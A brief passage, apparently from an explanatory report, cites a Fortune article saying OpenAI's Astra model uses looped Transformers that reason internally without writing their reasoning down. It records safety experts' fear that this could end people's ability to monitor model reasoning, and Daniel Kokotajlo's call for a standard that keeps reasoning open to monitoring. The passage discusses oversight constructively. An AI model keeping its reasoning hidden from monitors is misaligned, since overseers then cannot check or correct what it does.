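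Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. Several safety experts told Fortune that their main fear was that Astra would set a precedent and other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.
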